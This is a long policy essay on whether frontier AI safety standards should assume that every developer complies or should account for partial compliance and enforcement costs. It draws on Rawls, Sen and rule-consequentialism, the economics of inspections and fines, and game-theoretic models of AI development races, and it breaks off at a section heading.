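# Should AI safety standards assume that every developer complies, or allow for the costs of enforcement?

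## Two ways to derive a safety standard

An AI safety standard is a rule, binding or voluntary, on what a developer must do or show before or while it trains or deploys a model. Most of the debate over these standards concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A legislature, a regulator or one of these companies can write a standard by looking for the rule that would have the best results if every developer followed it, or for the rule that would have the best results given who will actually follow it and what it costs to make the rest comply. The two methods often lead to the same rule. When they don't, they can differ on how strict the standard should be, whom it should bind, and what a careful developer must still do once its rivals have ignored it.

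### A rule against training without security

One possible rule would forbid any developer to train a model past a certain capability, such as doing AI research without human help, until the developer can protect the model against theft by a foreign state. A thief would want the model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. RAND, a US research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief who has the weights can run the model cheaply and without the developer's restrictions. RAND sorts defences into five security levels. The top level, SL5, could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers.

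Those defences cannot be built quickly. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft calls for a training network with no outside connections, buildings modelled on those where the US government handles secret intelligence, and AI chips with protections that chip makers would need years to develop. They are working towards 2028 or 2029. Some of the measures would also slow the work. Large transfers out of the most protected zones would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might rule out training a model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues do not propose that anyone stop training in the meantime, which is a requirement added by the rule in the example.

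If every developer complies, they all wait to train models above the threshold, so no poorly guarded copy of one exists. Their competitive ranking changes little, but the models arrive some years later, which affects everybody, including the people who would have used them. If only the most careful developer complies, its rivals train past the threshold with ordinary security, and a thief targets them instead. The careful developer is delayed just as long and loses its lead.

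Suppose, using invented figures, that three developers each face a 50 per cent chance of having their weights stolen, that the required security cuts this to 10 per cent, and that the thefts are independent.

| Developers that obey | Chance that a thief gets at least one model | Gain from the last developer to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | – |
| 1 | 77.5% | 10 points |
| 2 | 59.5% | 18 points |
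| 3 | 27.1% | 32.4 points |

A lone complier bears a third of the industry's costs and provides about a sixth of the available safety, while the last developer to join provides more than half. If a thief made only one attempt and chose the weakest target, the first two compliers would add no safety. Complying alone may still have value that the table leaves out, such as showing that the security is feasible and making it cheaper for later developers.

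### Compliance and its costs

Full compliance is the assumption that every developer a standard addresses does all that it requires; philosophers usually call this "strict compliance". Partial compliance is anything less. Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* distinguishes two situations that the phrase covers. In the first, a theorist asks what people who intend to comply should do when others don't. Just war theory, for example, gives rules to a state under attack on the assumption that this state will follow them and the attacker won't. In the second, the theorist expects everyone to fall short and designs the requirements around that, as some people did when they argued about how much of a Covid lockdown the public would tolerate.

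The security rule could fail in two ways. One developer might build everything the rule requires while the other two build nothing. It would then be unclear what the compliant developer still owes and who should pay for the damage the other two do. Or all three might build the isolated network but skimp on vetting their staff. No developer would then be fully compliant, and the rule-maker would face a design problem of whether to simplify the rule, leave a margin of safety in it, or send inspectors to check staff vetting.

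Anyone designing a standard for general failure has to say what level of failure to expect and justify that choice. If they simply choose the current level, the standard can never require developers to do better than they already do. Kugelberg and Stemplowska raise this difficulty against "realist" political theory.

A developer may also fail to comply because it isn't able to. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. Assuming full compliance means assuming that developers are willing to comply, but a standard must still be within their abilities. A rule that demanded SL5 by next month would therefore be bad under either method.

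Compliance costs are what a developer spends or forgoes, including lost time, to meet a standard. Enforcement costs are the costs of making others comply: monitoring, auditing, litigation, sanctions, enforcers' mistakes, and the institutions that do this work. A developer that thinks only of money will compare its compliance costs with the expected penalty, which is the sanction multiplied by the chance that someone detects the breach and imposes the sanction. For that developer, a one-in-ten chance of a $100 million fine is about as bad as a certain $10 million bill. To raise the chance of a sanction, an enforcer needs verification, which means checking whether the developer meets the standard by using evidence rather than the developer's word.

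Frontier developers also write rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies linking model capabilities to required safeguards. A framework may contain an escape clause, which lets the developer relax its own standard if rivals do not keep to a similar one. It may also contain competitor-contingent commitments, which bind the developer only when rivals are behind or are taking comparable precautions. Both are responses to partial compliance, and whether they are good responses depends on a philosophical debate that began long before large models existed.

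### Rawls and the two uses of full compliance

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), looked for the principles that would govern a society in which nearly everyone complies with them. He called this strict-compliance theory, or ideal theory. Partial-compliance theory was to come afterwards and cover responses to injustice, such as punishment, just war and civil disobedience.

*Making Sense of Full Compliance* (Moen, 2022) shows that Rawls addressed the problem of compliance, though critics have often read him as wishing it away. Rawls thought a conception of justice was "seriously defective" if real people could not bring themselves to follow it willingly, and he was prepared to revise the principles if they were too demanding. He also held that people's willingness depends on knowing that others are doing their part, and he gave legal institutions the job of providing that assurance.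 For AI, this test is more useful than assuming that every developer complies. A standard fails the test if it would ruin a developer even when all its rivals complied. If it is bearable only while rivals comply, it can still pass, provided that someone assures developers of that compliance. The inspectors who provide this assurance have to be paid, so even the ideal approach includes some enforcement costs.

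Rawls's followers use the assumption of full compliance for two main purposes. The first is to set a target, because they argue that reformers need a picture of the just society to know what to work toward. The second is to determine each party's fair share. They argue that when some people don't contribute, fairness can't require anyone else to contribute more than they would have to if everyone did.

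### Sen's objection and the target

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues against aiming at perfectly just institutions, because describing them does not help us rank the imperfect ones we can choose between. In his example, we can tell whether Kanchenjunga is higher than Mont Blanc without knowing which mountain is the highest of all. Aiming at perfect institutions may also do harm, because institutions that suit people who always comply may not suit people who don't. Sen holds that we must choose institutions for the behaviour we can expect. On this view, a legislator weighing a disclosure law against an audit law should find out how developers would respond to each, rather than try to describe a perfect regime.

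The political philosopher A. John Simmons has replied that the better-looking of two reforms may be a dead end. May (2021), in *Why Strict Compliance?*, reports this reply with some doubt, which seems right. Only a very short-sighted comparison would overlook a dead end, and a distant goal can be worth using as a guide even if it isn't perfect.

Moen goes further and abandons the target altogether, citing what happens when people try to enforce an ideal. People game rules in ways that the rule-makers can't foresee. Danièle Nouy, while she chaired the European Central Bank's supervisory board, described banks finding a new way around the rules each time regulators closed the old one. Enforcement can also backfire. In December 2001 the Boston fire commissioner, annoyed at how many firefighters called in sick on Mondays and Fridays, replaced unlimited paid sick leave with fifteen days a year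 and docked the pay of those who took more. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year as the year before, and total sick days claimed rose from 6,432 to 13,431.

Moen compares this with experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which punishment worked very well. Each player gets a dollar and may put any part of it into a common pot, and every player then receives half of the pot. If ten players all put in their dollar, each gets $5. If only one player keeps the dollar, that player ends with $5.50 and the others with $4.50. Contributions usually start at around fifty cents and fall towards zero. Once the players may punish each other, at some cost to themselves, contributions rise towards the full dollar.

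Neither result comes from an industry anything like AI. A company with lawyers and shareholders probably responds to fines more as the players did than as the firefighters did. Its engineers may not, though, and inspectors depend on their candour to learn what happened during a training run. Moen's cases show that the effect of a penalty has to be found out case by case, which is reason enough not to copy a design that assumes full compliance.

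### Fair shares and what developers may demand of each other

The fair-share job holds up better, although it has also been criticized. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss Peter Singer's case of ten children drowning in a pond while ten adults stand on the shore. Each adult ought to save one child. If nine adults walk away, a strict fair-share view, like the one Liam Murphy defends for duties of beneficence, requires the tenth to save only one, though Murphy allows for an exception in special emergencies. Kugelberg and Stemplowska object that the shares depend on an arbitrary choice of when to count the adults. They add that if one adult had quickly saved all ten children, nobody would say the other nine still owed a rescue each, so what a person owes must depend partly on what remains to be done. They conclude that saving the children may require accepting unfairness.

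The pond is an imperfect guide to the security rule, because the remaining adult can save all ten children, while a lone careful developer can't secure its rivals' models. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explicitly set aside the version in which it takes all ten adults to save even one child, and the case in the table above lies somewhere between the two versions. The pressing question in such a case is whether the complier may do less than its share, and some philosophers think it may. Laura Valentini argues that a person may do nothing once others' non-compliance has made a contribution foreseeably pointless, and Moen reads Rawls as requiring contributions only to schemes that benefit the contributor as well as others. A competitor-contingent commitment applies the same reasoning to companies. That reasoning holds only to the extent that the contribution is pointless, and a contribution that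 still brings a sixth of the benefit is not entirely pointless.

May gives a different reason for starting from full compliance. He asks what members of a cooperative scheme can legitimately demand of one another. In his example, Anne is on the phone in the quiet car of a train, loudly planning to wreck a friend's romance. Bruno, in the next seat, has no standing to demand that she leave the friend alone, even though wrecking the romance is a much worse wrong than making the call. He may demand that she end the call, because the rule against calls is one of the terms on which the passengers share the car. If she refuses, her breach suspends his ordinary duty not to bother her, and he may fetch the conductor but not throw her phone out of the window.

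May argues that the quiet-car rule has to come first. It states what passengers owe each other when all of them follow it, and Anne's call counts as unfair only against that standard. Auxiliary rules then settle what Bruno may do about it. May also observes that a rule would be too fragile to work if it lost its force the moment one person broke it. An escape clause that frees a developer from everything as soon as any rival defects makes a safety standard fragile in this way. A clause that allows a measured response but keeps specified safeguards in place regardless works more like the conductor.

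May grants that moral arguments for tax codes, speed limits and workplace safety regulations should not presume that everyone will comply. A statute on frontier AI is a regulation of that sort, and his defence of Rawls does not support setting its strictness or its inspection budget as though every developer will obey. His argument applies to questions among the developers themselves about who has wronged whom by racing ahead and what the others may then do.

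### Counting the cost of getting a rule accepted

Rule-consequentialists have had the same dispute in a form closer to policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) defines their theory as one that selects rules solely by the goodness of their consequences, and then judges acts by those rules. But a rule's consequences depend on how many people follow it, so rule-consequentialists have to assume a figure for compliance.

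If we assume 100 per cent compliance, the best code would, oddly, leave out rules about punishment, self-defence and compensation, because nobody would need them and teaching them takes effort. A safety standard chosen in this way would provide for no inspectors, fines or protection for whistleblowers, because these cost money and would prevent nothing if every developer complied.

The philosopher Brad Hooker therefore judges a code by what happens when the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepts it, which he takes to mean about 90 per cent. Accepting a code involves more than outward conformity. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker describes a moral commitment as a set of dispositions to act and react in certain ways, together with the beliefs that go with them. He also counts against each code the full burden of getting people to accept it. A more demanding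 or complicated code does more good where people follow it, but it takes more time and psychological strain to instil, and this has to be done again with every generation. At some point the extra good no longer justifies the extra burden, even if the stricter code would be better for people who already accepted it. Economists who model regulation make much the same trade-off, except that their rules are enforced by inspectors and fines instead of being taught by parents and teachers.

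Two things change when the idea is applied to AI developers instead of humanity. First, a fixed compliance rate of 90 per cent becomes impossible, because with five frontier developers a single defector lowers compliance to 80 per cent. It also matters which developer defects, since a laggard with no model near the threshold does far less damage than a leader. Second, Hooker counts the cost of winning people over, but most of the cost of a safety standard may come from dealing with companies that haven't been persuaded.

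Hooker's theory still faces the pond problem even if it assumes an acceptance rate below 100 per cent. He considers ten people on a ship's deck and ten in the sea, where each person on deck could easily throw in a lifejacket but nine do nothing. A code suited to near-universal acceptance seems to require the tenth person to throw in only one lifejacket. A safety standard can likewise allow for some non-compliance on average and still give poor guidance to a developer when nearly all its rivals fail to comply.

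### The theory of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general result that explains why the ideal is an unreliable guide. An optimal arrangement usually requires several conditions to hold at once. If one of them can't be met, the best arrangement available will generally depart from the others too, and meeting more of the original conditions can leave people worse off than meeting fewer.

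Kugelberg and Stemplowska borrow an illustration from David Estlund. A patient in pain needs pill A, which causes nausea worse than the pain, and pill B, which stops the nausea. The best course is to take both. If pill B runs out, the patient should not keep taking pill A merely because it was half of the best course. In the security example, pill A stands for the careful developer's own delay, which has the side effect of passing the lead to developers with weaker security. Pill B stands for the rivals' compliance, which prevents that side effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives essentially this reason for separating what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

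The result also casts doubt on another use Rawls made of his ideal, which was to rank injustices by their distance from it. A regulator who measures progress by counting the companies that have signed up, or the safeguards in place, is measuring distance from the full-compliance rule, and the danger can grow even as that distance shrinks.

None of this shows that a developer should stop complying when others stop. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that partly implementing an ideal arrangement can be worse than not implementing it at all, but they left open when this is so. The patient knows that the nausea is worse than the pain, whereas a frontier developer has only a rough idea of how much harm would follow if it fell behind, and it stands to gain a great deal from believing that the harm would be large. Kugelberg and Stemplowska note that working out what full compliance would require can help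 eliminate this kind of self-serving bias. It also supplies a benchmark for measuring the harm from non-compliance, which is the gap between what would have happened had every developer built the security and what happens when some do not. Knowing how large that gap is and which developers caused it does not settle who should pay to close it.

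## The economics of a standard that cannot be fully enforced

Economists treat non-compliance as something a government can reduce by spending more on inspectors and courts. Past some point, the extra enforcement costs more than the extra compliance is worth. A government therefore has to decide both how strict to make a standard and how strongly to enforce it, and each choice affects the other. Most of the research concerns pollution and workplace safety, where regulators have had decades to learn how firms respond.

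### The expected penalty

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, asked how many offences a society should permit. He treated offenders as ordinary people who break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from other uses of their time and money. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, took the expected penalty as a first approximation of what deters them. He saw the cost of enforcement as the one decisive reason for a society to stop short of enforcing its laws completely.

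Heyes (1998) explains in *Making Things Stick* that when firms face the same expected penalty but have different compliance costs, those with low costs will comply and the rest will risk the penalty. A regulator that wants every firm to comply must raise the expected penalty above any firm's cost of complying.

The expected penalty for violating a standard can be far smaller than the cost of complying with it. Viscusi (1986), in *The Structure and Enforcement of Job Safety Regulation*, examined the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration in the early 1980s. A given enterprise could expect an inspection less than once in two centuries. The average inspection found fewer than two violations, and the average penalty was $57 per violation, so the expected penalty was under 60 cents a year. Inspectors visited larger workplaces more often, but even the average worker's site was inspected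 only once in 34 years. The regulations that the agency had proposed between 1975 and 1980 would cost $100 billion to $500 billion. Employers had stronger reasons to care about safety, since they paid an estimated $69 billion in higher wages for risky jobs and over $10 billion in premiums for workers' compensation insurance.

Compliance rates are also hard to measure. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, points out that "compliant" usually means only that the agency has failed to show a breach. In 1979, the US General Accounting Office estimated that only 3 per cent of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. An agency that cuts its inspections may therefore report higher compliance.

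### The case for a weaker standard

In 1979 W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser considered what an agency should do if it can't afford to make everyone comply. According to the summary in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (Jones 1989), they advised that in most circumstances the agency should choose a less stringent standard than it would under full compliance. They assumed a lump-sum penalty, which is the same for a firm that narrowly misses the standard as for one that ignores it. Under such a penalty, raising the standard makes the firms that go on complying safer, but others stop complying because it now costs them more than the penalty.

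An example with invented figures shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose that meeting a standard of *s* units of safety costs a developer *c* × *s*², where *c* measures how expensive safety is for that developer. Each further unit then costs more than the one before. Many developers are spread evenly from *c* = 0 to *c* = 1, and each unit of safety is worth 4 to the public. The net benefit is the value of the average developer's safety minus the average cost of providing it. The calculation leaves out fines because they only move money from developers to the state.

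If every developer complied, the net benefit would be 4*s* − *s*²/2, which peaks at 8 when the standard is 4. But suppose the regulator can impose an expected penalty of only 4. A developer then complies only if *c* × *s*² is 4 or less.

| Standard | Net benefit if all comply | Share that actually comply | Average safety | Actual net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 100% | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 44% | 1.33 | 4.4 |
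| 4 | 8 | 25% | 1 | 3.5 |

At a standard of 2, the developer with the highest costs pays 4 to comply, which is no more than the penalty, so everyone complies. At a standard of 4, the same developer would pay 16. Only developers with *c* below a quarter comply, and the rest provide no safety. A regulator that chose 4 because it is the best standard under full compliance would therefore get half the safety that a standard of 2 would produce.

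The developers that drop out save money, and they are the ones for which safety costs most. *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* similarly argues that a uniform standard is inefficient because it requires every firm to comply whatever the cost, and that a well-chosen enforcement policy could avoid this by allowing the firms with the highest compliance costs not to comply. In the illustration, however, moving from a standard of 2 to a standard of 4 saves developers 1.5 on average, while the public loses safety worth 4.

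### Penalties that grow with the breach

The result depends heavily on the penalty being a lump sum. Stigler had already noticed that when punishment doesn't rise with the offence, a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Likewise, a developer in the illustration that has decided to miss the standard gains nothing by coming close. Jones replied to Viscusi and Zeckhauser that their recommendation of restraint depends on how the penalty varies with the size of the violation.

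To see why, we can replace the lump sum with an expected fine of φ for each unit by which a developer falls short of the standard *s*. A developer that provides *a* units of safety now pays *c* × *a*² for the safety and φ × (*s* − *a*) in expected fines. One more unit of safety costs it about 2*ca* and saves it φ, so it adds safety until the two are equal, at *a* = φ/(2*c*), or until it reaches the standard, whichever comes first. Because φ/(2*c*) doesn't depend on *s*, a stricter standard doesn't change how much safety developers provide if they were already falling short, and it makes some of the others safer without making any less safe.

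With φ = 2, a developer that does nothing under a standard of 2 expects to pay 4, the same as under the lump sum. Raising the standard from 2 to 4 increases average safety from 1.69 to 2.39 and the net benefit from 5.6 to 7.7. Under the lump sum, the same change cut average safety from 2 to 1.

Jones reviewed American inspection and penalty policies and found that expected penalties vary with the breach. For recent environmental statutes, she concluded that agencies should make up for scarce resources by setting stricter standards, the opposite of the earlier advice. An early study of industrial air pollution by the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which Heyes cites, suggests that firms that break a rule seldom ignore it altogether. It found 65 per cent of sources in violation, but they were in violation only 11 per cent of the time, and their excess emissions came to 10 per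 cent of the standards.

Some fines are progressive, meaning that each further unit of shortfall costs more than the last. Tightening the standard then makes even violators improve, because it moves them to a part of the scale where each unit is fined more. *To Comply or Not To Comply?* (Arguedas 2008) draws an odd recommendation from this: the regulator should ban pollution if collecting fines costs society nothing and the regulator is content for the firm to violate. The ban makes the fine as large as possible, so the regulator can get the same result with fewer inspections.

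Arguedas goes on to show that the regulator can do better still by resetting the standard to the level of pollution the firm chose under the unrealistic one. The regulator inspects as often as before and charges a constant fine per unit, equal to the fine the firm was facing on its last unit. The firm pollutes exactly as much as it did, but it now complies, so nobody has to impose or collect a fine. This makes the new standard cheaper when sanctions are costly.

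The saving is real if each breach would otherwise mean a court case, although this argument seems merely to relabel the firm's existing conduct as "compliant". The argument applies to a single firm whose costs the regulator knows, and Arguedas says the answer may change when firms differ. No single standard matches what each of several different firms would have done, so a regulator might have to choose between writing a separate standard for each firm and tolerating some violations.

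Firms' ability to contest fines complicates Jones's reply. Heyes describes a model by Kambhu in which a firm can reduce its fines either by cleaning up or by paying lawyers to argue them down. A stricter standard increases the firm's shortfall, and therefore its fine, which makes lawyers a better investment. Once the lawyers have reduced the share of the fine that the firm actually pays, cleaning up saves it less money, so it cleans up less. With a constant fine per unit of shortfall, a stricter standard always makes violators in the model clean up less. Heyes notes that other kinds of fine could reverse this result, but the possibility that a stricter standard worsens violations matters for an industry whose members can afford to contest every fine.

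### Choosing the rule and the enforcement budget together

So far the expected penalty has been fixed. If the regulator can pay to raise it, the best standard depends on how much that costs. Suppose each unit of expected lump-sum penalty costs *k* per developer. Making every developer meet a standard of *s* requires an expected penalty of *s*², which is what compliance costs the developer with the highest compliance cost. The net benefit is then 4*s* − *s*²/2 − *ks*², which is highest when *s* = 2/(0.5 + *k*).

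When enforcement is free, this gives 4, the full-compliance answer. When *k* is 0.5, it gives 2. The regulator could still set a standard of 4 and enforce it fully, but the necessary penalty of 16 would cost 8 to provide, using up the whole net benefit. Every developer complies at the best standard, so in this case the regulator can allow for enforcement costs without expecting violations, by writing a weaker rule and paying to have everyone follow it.

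Immordino and Pagano (2003), in *Design and Enforcement of Legal Standards*, reach the same conclusion in a more general model. Identical firms sell a product whose quality buyers can't see, such as chicken that may have been treated with hormones. Without regulation, every firm supplies the lowest quality, because a firm that did better could not charge more for it. A government can impose a minimum quality and hire inspectors, but each additional inspector catches fewer violators than the last. A higher standard also costs more to meet, which gives firms more reason to violate it, so enforcement spending has to rise faster than the standard does. Immordino and Pagano prove that the best standard is above zero but below the quality that would be best if buyers could see it. The best standard rises with the largest penalty the government can impose, and a richer society can usually afford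 a higher standard.

The model also implies that a regulator cannot rely on fines to fund its work. When enforcement works, no firm breaks the rule and there are no fines to collect, so taxpayers have to pay for all of the inspectors.

Corruption makes enforcement less effective and further lowers the best standard a public-minded government can set. In *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*, a revised version of the paper, Immordino and Pagano (2003) compared environmental rules across countries and found stricter standards where incomes were higher and corruption was lower. That fits their theory, but rich countries may also have strict environmental rules because their citizens want them.

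Enforcement can be a substantial part of a standard's cost. Heyes reports a study by Mark Cohen of oil spills in US waters, which put the cost of preventing one more gallon from spilling at $5.50 in 1986 dollars. Of that, $3.98 went on the industry's own precautions and $1.52, or 27.6 per cent, on extra Coast Guard patrols. If enforcement took the same share of the last unit's cost in the illustration, *k* would be about 0.19 and the best standard about 2.9. That is well below 4, but much closer to it than the standard of 2 that *k* = 0.5 produced.

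A regulator can also try to lower *k* before it lowers the standard. Liu (2008), in *Essays on Environmental Policies Under Incomplete Enforcement*, modelled an agency that can carry out only a fixed number of inspections. The agency puts the highest emitters in a target group and inspects them more often. This generally worked better than inspecting firms at random, partly because firms compete to stay out of the group. Requiring firms to report their own breaches can also reduce enforcement costs, because the agency doesn't need to detect what a firm has admitted. But a firm that expects a heavy fine has less reason to report honestly, and Heyes mentions a model in which higher pollution penalties increase pollution for this reason.

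### When the fine is more than the firm can pay

Inspections are expensive and fines cost almost nothing to impose, so Becker's theory seems to imply that regulators should inspect rarely and fine violators everything they own. But a company with $1 billion in assets can't pay $10 billion, so raising the fine above $1 billion adds nothing to deterrence. In Immordino and Pagano's model, this limit is why the government can't reach the ideal standard.

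A ceiling on the expected fine also undoes much of Jones's reply. The table shows average safety, with the net benefit in brackets, if the fine is again 2 per unit of shortfall but the developers' limited assets keep the expected fine from exceeding 4.

| Expected penalty | Standard of 2 | Standard of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sum of 4 | 2.00 (6.0) | 1.00 (3.5) |
| 2 per unit of shortfall, no ceiling | 1.69 (5.6) | 2.39 (7.7) |
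| 2 per unit of shortfall, ceiling of 4 | 1.69 (5.6) | 1.00 (3.5) |

Under a standard of 4, a developer that does nothing is four units short and would owe 8, but it pays only 4. It would pay the same if it provided one or two units of safety, so the first two units save it nothing. For three-quarters of the developers, the remaining units don't save enough to justify the whole effort, so they do nothing, just as they did under the lump sum. A fine that rises with the breach supports a stricter standard only as long as the violator can pay the increase.

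Firms can limit how much they can be fined. Heyes cites research by Ringleb and Wiggins on large American corporations that put their most hazardous activities into subsidiaries with few assets, where the parent could not be fined for them. A frontier developer could do the same with a risky training run unless the law made the parent company liable. Legislatures also cap fines, often far below what a company could pay, as California's law on frontier AI does. *Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement* argues that when penalties are fixed, adjusting the standard can partly replace adjusting the fine.

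Fines large enough to bankrupt violators can also harm firms that comply. Davidson, Martin and Wilson (2012), in *Pigou, Becker and the Regulation of Punishment-Proof Firms*, consider firms that borrow from investors who can't tell which firms are breaking the rules. If the state catches a violator, it takes its fine first and the investors get what is left. Investors protect themselves by charging every firm a higher rate, so compliant firms help pay for the punishment of violators. Violators also borrow too much, since part of any loss falls on somebody else. Davidson and colleagues find that modest fines with frequent inspections are best when inspections are cheap, and that ruinous fines make sense only when inspections are expensive. Frontier developers depend on outside capital, so the effect could matter to them, but there are only a handful of these companies, and a large investor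 in one probably knows more about it than the investors in the model would.

### How far this applies to frontier developers

These models mostly describe many small firms that each do limited damage, whereas frontier AI has few developers and very large potential harms.

Having few developers makes some of the work easier. An agency responsible for five companies can keep staff at all of them, so none would go long without an inspection. It can also learn something about each developer's costs, although the developers know more and have reason to exaggerate. That brings the situation closer to the single firm in Arguedas's model. Recognising a breach once inside is harder. Heyes describes how a polluting firm can build clean, redundant parts of a plant to make an inspector less likely to find the illegal outlet. In his model, frequent inspections encourage this kind of concealment and thorough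 ones discourage it. An agency with only five companies to cover could inspect each one thoroughly.

Large penalties are also less believable when there are few developers. If a country has only five frontier developers and its government wants it to lead in AI, the government may not be willing to bankrupt one of them. The expected penalty depends on what developers think the government will actually do, and they may think it will settle.

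The usual argument for strict rules on dangerous technology is that greater harm justifies a stricter standard, but a stricter standard also needs a larger penalty to enforce it. If each unit of safety were worth 8 instead of 4, the best standard in the illustration would double, whatever the value of *k*, and the penalty needed to enforce it would quadruple. If the regulator can't raise the expected lump-sum penalty above 4, the best standard stays at 2, however much the safety is worth, because anything stricter drives developers out of compliance and reduces average safety. Greater danger is then a reason to find sanctions that aren't limited by a company's assets, such as prison for executives or an order to halt a training run, which prevents the dangerous act instead of fining the developer for it. A safety standard also has an advantage over suing for damages, because the state can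 penalise a developer for skipping a test while the developer still has money and before anyone has been hurt.

The biggest difference between pollution and AI may be how risks add up. For many pollutants the total matters, so a very clean plant can make up for a dirty one. But a single stolen or badly controlled model might do most of the feared damage, and then the least careful developer's safety matters more than the average. Under the lump-sum fine, that developer provides 2 units of safety when the standard is 2, and none when it is 4. With a fine of 2 per unit and no ceiling, it provides 1 unit under either standard. The stricter standard then raises average safety from 1.69 to 2.39, but only because developers that were already safer improve. Jones's argument still holds in that the stricter standard does no harm, but that standard doesn't help where the risk is greatest. The case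 for letting off the firms with the highest compliance costs fails. A regulator worried about the weakest developer should focus its inspections there, as in Liu's model, or help that developer pay for its safeguards.

Most real cases probably fall between the average and the minimum. In the earlier example of three developers guarding their models against theft, a strict rule cut the risk from 50 to 10 per cent for each developer that complied. If one of the three ignored the rule, the chance of at least one theft was 59.5 per cent. A weaker rule that all three obeyed would lower that chance if it brought each developer's risk below about 26 per cent. That target is much less ambitious than 10 per cent, so a regulator that doubts it can make the third developer obey the strict rule has good reason to choose the weaker one.

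But that holds only if weaker safeguards still provide some protection. If the likely thief is a state that can defeat all but the strictest security, a weaker rule costs money without preventing the theft. The illustration has the same limitation, because its first unit of safety is worth as much as its fourth. Where safeguards work only above some threshold, a regulator that can't afford to enforce that threshold gains nothing by setting the standard below it. It has to increase enforcement or protect the public some other way.

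All these calculations also treat each developer's cost of complying as independent of what its rivals do. But a developer that would lose its lead by complying faces a higher cost when its rivals cheat, so an expected penalty just large enough to keep every developer in compliance may be too small to hold the rest once one starts cheating.

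## Models of an AI race in which some developers comply

A developer that skips a safety standard saves money and gains ground on rivals that comply, so how much it benefits from skipping the standard depends on what its rivals do. Game theorists have studied this with models of AI races. The numbers in these models are assumptions, not estimates from data on real developers.

### One round of the race

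Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a model that several later papers extend. Two developers race for supremacy in a field of AI. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, at a cost *c*, and moves at speed 1, or ignores them, at no cost, and moves at a higher speed *s*. The developers share a fixed market benefit *b* each round in proportion to their speeds.

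Suppose *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. Two safe developers each get half the market, worth 2, and pay 1 for precautions, leaving each with 1. If only one is safe, the unsafe one takes 1.5/2.5 of the market, worth 2.4, while the safe one takes 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after paying for precautions.

| Payoff to a developer that is | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

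A developer earns 1.4 more by ignoring the precautions, whatever its rival does. Two unsafe developers also earn more than two safe ones, because precautions cost money and earn nothing within a single round.

Suppose that an unsafe developer gets caught with probability *p* and earns nothing in that round, while a safe rival takes the whole market. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer earns 2.4 × (1 − *p*) on average, compared with 1 for complying, so complying earns more once *p* is above 1 − 1/2.4, or about 58 per cent. Against an unsafe rival, the threshold is lower, at about 43 per cent, because a safe developer gets the rival's customers whenever the rival is caught. Between those two figures, each developer does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Getting both developers to comply therefore takes more enforcement than getting one to comply.

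### The prize and the risk of disaster

These figures leave out the prize *B*, which goes to the developer that finishes the race first, or is split if there is a tie. They also leave out the risk of disaster. A developer that always ignores precautions has a probability *p*ᵣ of losing everything it has earned, and one that ignores them half the time has half that probability.

In the main example of a short race, the prize is 10,000 and a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish, so the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with only 4 from the market. An unsafe developer that gets caught loses the round's revenue but can still win the prize, so even certain detection would hardly deter it.

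Payoffs in a short race depend on speed and the risk of disaster, *p*ᵣ. If we measure them in units of the prize's value per round, two safe developers get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), so against a safe one it wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time. The model counts this as 1.5 per round, so the unsafe developer expects 1.5 × (1 − *p*ᵣ) and its rival gets nothing. Two unsafe developers expect 0.75 × (1 − *p*ᵣ) each. Both developers are therefore better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe when *p*ᵣ is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 per cent.

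To model whether developers will be safe, Han and colleagues assume a population of developers that tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. Safety spreads only if safe developers would earn more than unsafe ones against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires *p*ᵣ to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 per cent.

| Risk of disaster | Better for the developers | What spreads |
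|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | All unsafe | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | All safe | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | All safe | Safe development |

Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs regulation only in the middle range. The payoffs imply a further dividing line at 67 per cent. Below it, a developer gains by defecting even if it is certain its rival will comply, so only a penalty or a reward will change its behaviour. Between 67 and 78 per cent, a developer will comply if it is sure its rival will, but may not if it has doubts. At these levels, a regulator could achieve full compliance just by assuring each developer that the others will comply, as Rawls expected legal institutions to do.

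Adding developers widens the middle range and eliminates the top one, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found less unsafe behaviour when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. They suggest that a regulator could then focus on the few with many competitors. Frontier developers mostly all compete with one another, so the original model probably describes them better.

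Much of this depends on the assumption that the winner takes the whole prize. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models largely share this assumption, but that AI development need not be an arms race if institutions and markets favour cooperation. If coming second were worth nearly as much as coming first, safe developers would have less to fear from unsafe ones.

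### Over-regulation

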